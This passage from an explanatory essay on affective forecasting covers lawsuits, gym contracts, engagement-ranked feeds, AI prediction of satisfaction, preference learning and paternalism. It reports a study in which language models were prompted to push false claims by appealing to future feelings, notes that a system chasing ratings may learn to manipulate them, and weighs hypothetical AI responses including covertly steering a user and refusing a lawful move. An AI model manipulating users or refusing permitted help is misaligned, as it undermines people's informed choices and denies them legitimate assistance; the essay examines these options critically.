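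The theory drew two replies. Huang's *Emotional Adaptation and Lawsuit Settlements* (2008) objected that some plaintiffs want justice or revenge, and may still want it after their mood has recovered. Swedloff's *Accounting for Happiness in Civil Settlements* (2008) pointed to the surveys in which disabled people recovered only partly. Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur replied in *Describing the Effect of Adaptation on Settlement* (2009) that the critics had misrepresented many of their arguments. Their original essay had already excluded injuries that cause constant or worsening pain. So if the theory is right, delay should encourage settlement more after the loss of a limb than after an injury that causes chronic back pain.

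A lawsuit may also slow the recovery that the theory depends on. If Bagenstos and Schlanger are right that plaintiffs come to believe their own testimony, a plaintiff who spends two years preparing to describe a ruined life could stay unhappy and keep demanding a large settlement. If she does recover and settles for less, the lower sum may not compensate her for what she suffered at the start.

### Putting a price on bereavement

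The economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Death, happiness, and the calculation of compensatory damages*, propose a way to value a loss without asking anyone to predict it. They use surveys to estimate how much bereavement lowers well-being and how much income raises it. In a simple version,

well-being = a + b × income + d × bereavement

where bereavement is 1 for someone who has lost a relative and 0 for everyone else, and d is negative. The income that would offset the loss is −d/b. If a death lowers well-being by 2 points and each extra $10,000 a year raises it by 0.1, the answer is $200,000 a year.

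The data came from about 10,000 people in Britain whom researchers had followed since 1991. According to *Putting a Price Tag on Death*, Oswald and Powdthavee calculated that it would take $220,000 a year to return someone's well-being to its level before a bereavement. They found that distress was greatest after the death of a spouse, then a child, then a parent. At the time, British law gave a surviving spouse, or the parents of a child who had died, a fixed sum of about $20,000.

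The figure is large partly because extra income raises well-being so little. If the true effect of income were twice as large, the figure would fall to $110,000. That effect is hard to measure because cheerfulness may help people earn more, and high earners may work longer hours that make them less happy. Oswald and Powdthavee suggest a way to correct for such problems. They also consider whether bereavement changes how much money improves a person's well-being.

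The total depends on how quickly grief fades, too. If a share r of the loss remains from each year to the next, and the payments fall with it, they add up over a long life to about

$220,000 / (1 − r)

The total is $440,000 if half the loss remains from one year to the next, and $1.1 million if four fifths remains. A court could pay every widow the average sum, which would spare her from proving her misery to a jury. But a widow whose grief lasted unusually long would receive too little.

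## Products that profit from mispredicted satisfaction

A seller can profit when a buyer expects a product to make her happier than it will, because she may pay more than it is worth to her. But a disappointed buyer may instead have mispredicted how much she would use the product. Suppose a woman buys a treadmill expecting to run on it 100 times and get 5 units of enjoyment from each run, for a total of 500, but gets only 300. She may have run 100 times and got only 3 units from each run, which is mispredicted feeling, or she may have got 5 units from each run but run only 60 times, which is mispredicted use. A survey that asked only how satisfied she was with the treadmill could not distinguish between these errors.

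A seller can also profit from someone who predicts correctly but lacks self-control. A man may know that if he opens a video app at ten, he will still be watching at midnight and wish he had gone to bed. Telling him how he will feel won't help, but an app that locks itself at eleven might.

### Gym contracts

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, analysed the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 could have bought passes at $10 a visit instead. In their first six months they went 4.36 times a month on average and paid $17.27 per visit. Passes would have been cheaper for 80 per cent of them. Over the full length of their membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423 and would have saved $614 by using passes.

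These members may have expected to go more often. At $80 a month, a membership is cheaper than passes only for someone who goes more than eight times a month. In a survey at a Californian shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while members of the three clubs averaged 4.17 visits. But the survey had only 48 respondents, none from these clubs. Quartz describes a study that compared predictions and visits for the same people. Its 836 new gym members predicted three visits a week on average, but went about twice in the first week and only once a week after eight weeks.

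A member who knows she is lazy might also choose the monthly fee on purpose, because it makes each extra visit free. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this could explain why people overpay, but not why they cancel so late. On average, members paid $187 for the 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that someone who foresees her own procrastination cancels within days or weeks, while someone who expects to be more disciplined tomorrow than she is today can delay for more than two months. Pressure from staff could also explain some of the results.

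Signing a binding contract is weak evidence that people know they lack self-control. In an experiment with 1,292 gym members, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, found that many accepted both contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often, even though a contract to go less is no use to someone trying to overcome laziness.

DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym study measured visits, not feelings, so it isn't direct evidence that people mispredict their happiness, even though members got less than they expected for their money. Some members may have overestimated how often they would go because they expected exercise to be more pleasant than it was. Others may have enjoyed every session but failed to foresee how tired they would be after work.

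### Advertising, returns and cancellation

The survey of home buyers is still the clearest evidence that buyers mispredict their feelings. The study of students' important purchases supports the same conclusion but is very small.

An advertisement can encourage the error by presenting the product on its own. Viewers asked to picture themselves in a hot tub on a summer evening are unlikely to think about cleaning it in November. A warning that they will regret missing the sale prompts another doubtful forecast, since the coin-toss study suggests people overestimate how bad a loss will feel.

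An advertisement can raise sales without misleading anyone, because viewers may have underestimated the product before they saw the advertisement. Its promise may also come partly true, as it did with the cartoons that viewers expected to be funny. Researchers could better test whether it misleads people by showing it to a random half of shoppers, recording everyone's forecasts and asking the buyers months later how satisfied they were.

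The right to return a product helps buyers who discover their mistake in time. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online or on the doorstep, without giving a reason. The United States has no general federal right to return online purchases, although many shops accept returns. Two weeks may be long enough if the buyer's excitement fades quickly, as it might for someone who ordered a coat on a freezing day, but it is too short if the pleasure fades slowly. Suppose a hot tub gives its owner 10 units of enjoyment a week at first, and 80 per cent of that remains from each week to the next. After two weeks she gets 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, and after five weeks 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3. If she needs 4 units a week for the tub to be worth its price, she will not regret buying it until after the 14 days have ended.

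A generous return policy can also increase sales. Someone may order a lamp thinking she can send it back. Like the students with their mugs, she may not foresee how attached she will become to it. Keeping the lamp isn't necessarily a mistake, since she may like it more once it is hers.

Early experience can mislead people about how much they will use a product. The new gym members went most often in their first week, so a free trial would have made membership look like better value than it was. The renewal terms matter more. The clubs' annual contract ended unless members renewed it, and people who started with one lost nothing on average compared with buying passes. They also went somewhat more often than monthly members, so the contract may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

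American law focuses on making subscriptions easier to cancel. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, obtain the buyer's consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. In the European Union, online sellers have had to provide a clearly labelled way to withdraw from a contract on their websites since June 2026.

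Easier cancellation should help people who want to cancel but keep putting it off. It does less for a gym member who still expects to start going next week. A contract that ends automatically would protect that member better. Someone who knows she lacks self-control may need a limit she can set in advance and cannot immediately remove.

### A platform that learns from clicks

Social media companies optimise for engagement, which means they decide what to show people largely by predicting what they will click on, watch or reply to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that optimising for engagement can harm users even if the company only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

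In their model, a user views a series of items, such as posts or videos. While she is still interested, each item is worth v̄ to her on average, but it takes time that she could have spent on something else worth W. After each item she remains interested with probability q. Once she has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but an impulse to see one more keeps her going with probability p each time. The expected number of items she views is

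T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the net value she expects from the visit is

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time when she wants to leave but keeps viewing. If S would be negative, she does not visit.

In an invented example, v̄ is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She is interested for 10 items on average, which gives her a net value of 5. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content harder to stop viewing.

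| Impulse to continue (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that measures only how long people stay would consider each change an improvement until she suddenly quit. It also could not tell these changes from real improvements. If better content kept her interested for 14 items instead of 10, with no impulse to continue, she would view as many items as in the third row, but her net value would be 7 instead of 1.

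Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always bad for users. Suppose v̄ rises with the impulse to continue, p, as v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where her net value is 6. But the company maximises viewing at a p of about 0.9, where she views nearly 19 items and her net value is again zero.

The user in this model makes no forecasting error. She knows how much the visit will be worth, including the time she will waste, and her only problem is self-control. Without that assumption, her net value can fall below zero. Suppose p is really 0.9 but she believes it is 0.8. She expects a net value of 1, so she visits, views 19 items and ends up with 5 − 9 = −4. Her mistake is about how long she will stay, as with the gym members. She could also lose by overestimating how much she will enjoy each item, which would be an error in predicting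 her feelings.

### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

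Users wanted to see tweets like those Twitter's algorithm chose only slightly more than the latest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices made users angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) but also somewhat happier (by 0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so it seems to have raised use without making users much more satisfied.

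Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a company choosing from a larger pool could find more civil tweets from opponents.

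Later research on X, formerly Twitter, supports part of this picture. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study in which 715 users answered questions about 19 personal values. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that the algorithmic feed contained 39 per cent more toxic content than the feed of followed accounts. The increase was 80 per cent for left-leaning users, but there was no reliable difference for right-leaning users.

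However, a post can conflict with someone's values and still please them. A man who values humility may enjoy watching a celebrity boast. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when users chose which values their feeds should promote, the resulting order was unrelated to the engagement ranking. This finding does not show which ranking leaves people more satisfied a month later. Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment in which a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users reduced toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. None of these studies asked people to predict how using a feed would make them feel, so they cannot show that users mispredict it.

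### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Researchers can also test what a product does for its users by paying some of them to stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments were no less happy without social media, and some were happier. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report the largest experiment in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). Before the 2020 American presidential election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, about 20 times as many people as in the largest earlier experiment, published in 2020 by two of the same researchers. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week.

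After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Facebook users offered the longer break scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined index than those offered the shorter one. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041, which was not significant after a correction for the many outcomes tested (p = .14). These effects are small. If scores are normally distributed, a random person from the longer-break Facebook group would score better than a random person from the shorter-break group about 52 per cent of the time. By comparison, a review that Allcott and colleagues cite found that psychological treatments improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

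The experiment may understate the effect of social media, because participants who gave up Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who gave up Instagram spent all of it on them. It therefore mainly compares these platforms with other things people do on their phones. Some participants also answered up to two weeks after their accounts had reopened. On the other hand, participants received an extra $125 for the longer break and knew the experiment was about giving up social media, either of which could have influenced their answers.

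Everyone who took part had agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week, so they seem to have wanted payment for something that slightly improved their mood. They may have mispredicted how leaving would make them feel. But they may instead have wanted compensation for missing news and messages from friends, or have accepted money for something they would have done for free. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how they expected to feel without the platform.

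### Chatbots that appeal to future feelings

Unlike an advertisement, which makes the same promise to everyone, a chatbot can ask a customer what she hopes for or fears and adapt its argument. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) included "affective forecasting" among 11 persuasion strategies for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They instructed a model to suggest that people who rejected its view would feel regretful, anxious or excluded, and that those who accepted it would feel proud, safe or socially approved of.

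The models used these strategies to argue for false statements, such as the claim that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. Each model argued with another copy of itself, and the researchers counted how often the listening copy accepted the falsehood. The table shows the success rates for three models, in per cent.

| Model | No set strategy | Appeal to future feelings | Clear, memorable language |
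|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 25.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4 | 43.0 | 53.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 |

For three of the models, appealing to future feelings made little difference or slightly reduced success. For the fourth, GPT-4o, it helped a little with three of four types of statement. When free to use any approach, the models rarely used this one. GPT-4o, which also classified the arguments, found it in 5.8 per cent of its own and in no more than 3.2 per cent of those by the other models.

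These results provide little evidence about whether the strategy works on people, because the listeners were language models and people have little reason to feel regret about where Eugen Roth worked. A customer deciding whether to cancel a subscription has more at stake, and a chatbot could tell her how much she would miss it. Researchers could test the strategy by having a chatbot appeal to some customers' future feelings and only describe the product to others, then comparing both groups' forecasts with their later satisfaction.

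AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, could profit from all three errors. A lonely man may overestimate how much comfort one will give him, pay for a year and stop using it partway through, or talk to it until three in the morning when he knows he should sleep. He could also underestimate the comfort and never try it. Like a long visit to a social media site, a long conversation doesn't show the company whether he stayed because it helped him or because he found it hard to say goodbye. Training on users' ratings would add information, but a rating given straight after a chat may not reflect how he feels the next day.

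### When disappointed customers leave

A common reply is that exaggeration doesn't pay, because disappointed customers stop buying. This is often true of things people buy regularly. Suppose a café earns $10 a month from each regular customer. If it attracts 100 customers with an honest description and 80 per cent of them stay from each month to the next, it earns

100 × $10 / (1 − 0.8) = $5,000

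from them in total. If an exaggerated description attracts 150 customers but only half stay each month, it earns 150 × $10 / (1 − 0.5) = $3,000. Honesty pays better. But for something people buy only once, such as a wedding package, the same figures give $1,000 for honesty and $1,500 for exaggeration. Reviews can restore some of the discipline, although buyers tend to rely more on descriptions than on other people's reactions.

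Customers also have to notice that the product disappointed them and blame the seller. Someone who misremembers her forecast may think the product was about as good as she expected, and a gym member who stops going may blame her own laziness. The gym can profit from her absence, since she keeps paying without using the equipment. DellaVigna and Malmendier argue that if customers overestimate their self-control, the most profitable contract charges less per visit than the visit costs the club, renews automatically and takes some effort to cancel. Most gyms in the Boston area charged monthly members nothing per visit and renewed their contracts automatically. Competition may not change this, because a gym that charged only for visits would look expensive to people who expect to go three times a week.

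In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users leave a platform only when a visit is no longer worth anything to them. The threat of losing them stops the company from making visits worse than not visiting, but it can still take away all the value users once got. If users also underestimate how long they will stay, the company can make visits worse than not visiting until users learn from experience.

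## Whether an AI can predict a person's satisfaction better than the person can

Suppose the woman with the job offer predicts that her happiness in the new job will be 80 out of 100, and an AI predicts 60. She should trust the AI's number over her own only if its predictions are usually closer than people's own forecasts to how they end up feeling. An AI could estimate how satisfied people of her age, income and health tend to be without being able to predict how a move would change her own satisfaction. Most of the evidence is about the easier task of estimating how satisfied strangers already are.

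### Estimating satisfaction from a survey profile

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six language models on 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Each model read a profile of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, including age, work, religion and household income on a ten-step scale, and then predicted the person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10.

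| Source | Rise in satisfaction per income step | Standard deviation within income groups |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 0.22 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.28 | 0.95 |

All six models reproduced the link between income and satisfaction but made it slightly too steep. They understated the variation within income groups by 24 to 60 per cent. These are comparisons between groups, so they don't show how far a model's prediction was from any one person's answer.

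Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested how closely four older language models could predict individual people's survey answers, using data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while an ordinary regression was off by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers in the same survey. They also asked the language models for a number from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have added to the errors.

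The older models overestimated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, and gave too little weight to how free people feel. They also understated differences between countries. After adjustment for personal characteristics, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly fell within half a point of that level. Their errors were largest for the least satisfied people, who might benefit most from good advice.

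Healthy people exaggerate the effects of illness too, and a model trained on text may learn the mistaken beliefs about happiness that people write down. It would then tend to confirm a person's error instead of correcting it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested a related possibility by giving the models made-up research papers, which reported, for example, that hearing unicorn voices raises satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowers it. Three of the four models then also changed their predictions for people with similar-sounding experiences that the papers had not mentioned. This shows that models can extend claims to things described in similar words, but not that they learned their errors about health this way.

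### Why good predictions vary less than people do

The low variation in the models' predictions is not itself an error. Two people with identical profiles may differ greatly in satisfaction, and the best single prediction for both is the average for people like them. Suppose a model's predictions are right on average, correlate r with the outcome and have k times its standard deviation. Their mean squared error, as a share of the outcome's variance, is

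1 + k² − 2kr

A predictor's mean squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of its predictions equals that of the outcome multiplied by the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.5, an ideal predictor varies half as much as the outcome, and its error is 0.75 times the outcome's variance. A predictor with the same correlation that varies as much as the outcome has an error equal to the full variance, which is no better than guessing the average for everyone.

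Within income groups, the standard deviation of Gemini's predictions was 76 per cent of that of people's answers, the closest match among the models. That much variation would be ideal only if the predictions also correlated at 0.76 with the answers, and GPT's 40 per cent would be ideal only at a correlation of 0.40, so we can't tell from the variation alone which model was more accurate. Powdthavee found that ordinary regression also understated variation. The missing variation matters more to a government that wants to know how many people are very unhappy.

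### Predicting a change

Neither study tested whether a model can predict how a person's satisfaction will change after a choice, and neither compared the models with people's own forecasts. Powdthavee changed only the income in 2,000 profiles, and Claude Sonnet 5 raised its prediction by 0.15 points per income step. But nobody's income had actually changed, so there were no later reports to check the predictions against. The profiles also left out current happiness and satisfaction, which a person forecasting her own future would know.

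Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, came closer to predicting change. They trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people over many years. Given people's life events, the model reproduced the average drop in life satisfaction after a medical diagnosis, but this does not show that it could predict how much one patient's satisfaction would fall. Liu and colleagues also warn that the model gives no reliable estimate of its uncertainty, which it would need before anyone used it to advise individuals. The same panel has asked people to predict their satisfaction five years ahead, so researchers could compare such a model with people's own forecasts.

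### People against film recommenders

The closest direct comparison with people's own forecasts used film recommender systems instead of language models. These systems predict a person's ratings from that person's past ratings and those of many others, much like surrogation on a large scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, analysed data from MovieLens, a website that had asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later, on a scale from half a star to five stars.

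| Source of prediction | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Recommenders the researchers trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 64% to 67% |

The members predicted their own ratings more accurately than any of the machines did, but they were not reliably better than the trained recommenders at ranking two films correctly, which is what matters when choosing between them. For older films that many people had rated, the machines did at least as well as the members. Adding the members' forecasts to all the information available to the machines reduced the mean squared error by 26 per cent, so the members knew something about their own tastes that was missing from the data.

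Only about 2 per cent of the 26,020 forecasts led to a usable rating, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. Members may also have rated a film to match their forecast. To check this, Chen and colleagues examined 238 forecasts for films that members had rated at least a month earlier but now said they had not seen. These forecasts could not have influenced the earlier ratings, and the two still correlated at 0.67. However, a faint memory of the film could have influenced the forecast.

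Someone who has seen hundreds of films has had plenty of practice at predicting how much they will like the next one, but a patient about to start dialysis has had no such practice. An AI that knew what thousands of other patients had reported might predict the patient's satisfaction better than the patient could. Forecasts of ordinary days could also be improved, since people in the study by Moeck and colleagues exaggerated how much better or worse than usual a day would be. We can't tell from the film study whether an AI would do better in either case.

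### Learning from choices

An AI could also try to learn what satisfies someone from their choices, as platforms do with clicks. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's goals or values from their behaviour. It goes wrong when people base their choices on mistaken forecasts. Suppose a man expects 8 units of satisfaction from option A and 7 from option B, but would really get 5 from A and 7 from B. He chooses A, and a system that learns from his choices would wrongly rate A as better for him.

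His choice depends on the difference between his forecasts, which has two parts:

forecast difference = real difference + difference in forecasting errors

Here that is 1 = −2 + 3. The system could estimate the 1 more precisely by watching more of his choices, but it could not divide the 1 into −2 and 3. Many systems treat mistakes as random noise, which averages out over many choices, but a consistent overestimate of A does not average out.

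Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that allows for some consistent mistakes. It considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe and how strongly they favour immediate rewards, and calculates which of them would be most likely to act as observed. A reward d steps away gets a weight of

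1 / (1 + kd)

where a larger k means more impatience. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A system that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, because the person chose them more often. The new system gave a probability of 59 per cent that the person preferred the café, since the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café.

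This agreement shows that the system reasons somewhat as people do, but not that it is right, because the diner was imaginary. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgment. Their system also assumes that people know how much they will enjoy each meal. It allows for weak self-control and for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, but not for affective forecasting errors. Researchers could add a term for exaggerated forecasts, but they would need evidence other than people's choices to set its size.

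A person's mistakes can help an AI system infer what they prefer, if the system models the mistake correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so their behaviour does not reveal which reward they prefer, whereas an overoptimistic person reveals their preference by taking the risk and going for the larger one.

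### Why choices alone cannot reveal mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how good each action is for them in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

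The planner, which turns a person's values into behaviour, includes all the person's mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any values, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. So even a system that knew what someone would do in every possible situation could not work out their values without further assumptions. The table shows three explanations of the man's choice of A.

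| Explanation | Real value of A | Real value of B | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He forecasts correctly | 8 | 7 | Takes what he will like more |
| He overestimates A | 5 | 7 | Adds 3 to A, then takes the higher |
| He works against himself | 2 | 3 | Takes what he will like less |

The last explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot reject it by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually would. If we reverse a person's values and assume that they always act against those reversed values, we predict the same behaviour, and the description is hardly any longer. One of the simplest explanations is that people value exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that a realistic account of someone's values and biases would be more complicated than these explanations.

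To rule out the absurd explanations, a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People make these assumptions all the time. If a friend keeps returning to a job that makes her cry, we suspect a mistake because we assume she doesn't want to be miserable.

With enough assumptions, an observer can learn a lot from a person's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, describes a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards, apart from a constant. But it also warns that a model with a wrong assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that no simple model can fully capture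 how preferences lead to behaviour, so some error is likely.

### Ratings after the experience

Ratings collected after a choice can supply some of the missing information. If the man forecasts 8 for A and later rates it 5, the system can estimate that he overestimated his satisfaction by 3 points. This assumes that his later rating measures what he values better than his choice did. The assumption is reasonable for a holiday, but not for a job he took to support his family.

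The rating also tells the system nothing about B. If B would have given him only 4, he was right to choose A even though he overestimated it. And ratings of chosen options can make people look too optimistic when they are not. Suppose two options would each really give a woman 6 units, and each of her forecasts is equally likely to be 4 or 8, independently of the other. Her forecasts are right on average. But she takes the option with the higher forecast, which is 8 three times out of four, so her average forecast for what she chooses is

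(0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 4) = 7

A person might forecast a satisfaction of 7 for the option she chooses and then experience 6, even though her forecasts are right on average. A system with only her choices and ratings would find an overestimate of one unit. If it subtracted that unit from every forecast, the forecasts would become too low.

Researchers could avoid this problem by studying cases where chance decides who gets what, such as the dormitory lottery. They could record each person's forecasts for all the options beforehand, have an AI make its own predictions, and compare both with how people felt in the places they got. They would have to keep the AI's predictions secret until the end. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings move towards a prediction they have seen, so a woman told that she will rate her new job 60 may do so partly because she heard the prediction.

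An AI that influences people's choices can similarly draw false conclusions from those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. Asking buyers for ratings a month later could expose the mistake. But if the system's goal is to get high ratings, it may learn to influence those too.

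## Whether an AI should defer to a person's prediction or correct it

A man in Michigan asks an AI to help him move to California because he expects to be happier there. He wants a budget, a list of neighbourhoods and a letter to his landlord. The California study suggests that he may be expecting too much. The table lists what the AI could do, starting with the response that interferes least with his choice.

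| Response | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Help as asked | Writes the budget, the list and the letter |
| Ask a question | Asks what he hopes will be different in California |
| Report how others fared | Tells him how satisfied people were after similar moves |
| Advise against | Says openly that he should stay and why, but helps if he still wants to go |
| Steer covertly | Leaves out the best neighbourhoods so that he loses interest |
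| Refuse | Declines to help because it predicts he will regret moving |

The order of the last two is debatable. He knows about a refusal and can get help elsewhere, but he can't resist steering that he doesn't notice.

### The argument for correcting him

An argument for correcting his forecast needs four premises:

1. He wants to be more satisfied with his life.
2. His forecast is wrong.
3. The AI can predict his satisfaction better than he can.
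4. Correcting him does him no wrong.

A man considering a move to California says he wants to be happier, but by that he may mean living near his daughter or finding out whether he can manage on his own. He might go even if he knew his mood would stay the same. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an athlete who is in pain while training but proud of a personal record. An AI that corrected her forecast of how the training would feel would miss her reason for doing it. The AI could ask the man whether he would still want to move if he expected to feel about the same in California. If he says yes, his forecast of how he will feel hardly matters to the decision.

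Even if he does want satisfaction, a bias that people show on average does not show that his own forecast is wrong. The California study did not follow anyone who moved, and the home buyers became more satisfied, though by less than they had forecast.

Suppose people who move overestimate their later satisfaction by 10 points out of 100 on average, and individual errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. About 31 per cent of movers then do not overestimate at all. The man forecasts 80 for California and correctly expects 60 if he stays. Subtracting the average error gives 70, which is still above 60. The probability that he would be more satisfied in California is

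P(80 − error > 60) = P(error < 20) = 69 per cent

The AI would be right about the bias, but moving would still be the better bet. If he had forecast 65, the same correction would lower his forecast to 55 and the probability to 40 per cent. Correcting an average bias therefore changes the decision mainly when the two options are close.

The least certain premise is that the AI predicts better, because the studies of language models did not compare their predictions with people's own forecasts. The AI also has only what the man has told it about his evenings in Michigan, which he knows firsthand.

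### Soft and hard paternalism

Correcting him might also wrong him, even if the AI is right. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism in 1972 as, roughly, interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's good. By this definition, telling the man how other movers fared is not paternalism, because he can still do everything he could before. Covertly steering him does not physically stop him either, but it keeps him from judging the options for himself, so a broader definition counts it as paternalism.

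In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. He thought a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if the person doesn't know the danger and there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide. Moving to California is a risk of this kind, and there is plenty of time to warn someone about it.

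Joel Feinberg developed this distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows others to interfere only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for example because the person is misinformed or under pressure, or temporarily, to find out whether it is voluntary enough. Hard paternalism allows others to override even an informed, voluntary choice for the person's own good. Feinberg also thought that more dangerous and irreversible choices should be more clearly voluntary. By this standard, the AI has more reason to question the man if he plans to sell his house than if he plans to rent in California for six months.

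It is more reasonable to ask whether the man lacks information he would want than whether his forecast is mistaken. If he lacks such information, the AI can give it to him, and if he still wants to go, his choice is an informed one. A supporter of correction could argue that a mistaken forecast makes his choice involuntary, like the walker's choice to cross the bridge. But people mispredict their feelings to some extent in most important choices. If every such error made a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would allow interference almost everywhere and would hardly differ from hard paternalism.

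Giving the man information also limits the damage when the AI is wrong, because he can check what it tells him and weigh it against things the AI does not know. If the AI overrides him, he has to live with its mistake. This protection disappears if the AI selects facts to steer him toward a particular choice. For example, it could say only true things but mention only the movers who regretted leaving. One test is whether the AI could tell him why it chose those facts without defeating its purpose.

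The evidence therefore supports asking the man what he hopes for, giving him a fair account of how others fared, and then helping him budget for the move. If high hopes help people carry out their plans, the AI should give this account before he commits. It would have grounds to advise against moving if he mentioned something that made the move look unwise in his case, such as a plan to spend his last savings on the deposit. Refusing to help in order to protect him is harder to defend, because budgeting for a lawful move harms nobody else.

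### A move that changes what he values

Even a perfect forecast might not settle what a person should choose. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change the preferences by which they judge the result. Her best-known example is having a child. A childless person cannot fully imagine what it will be like, and may later judge life as a parent by values that parenthood has changed.

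In an invented example, the man now weights closeness to his family at 0.7 and outdoor life at 0.3. After five years in California, the weights would reverse. The table shows how each life scores out of 10.

| Place | Family | Outdoor life | Score by his present values | Score by his later values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
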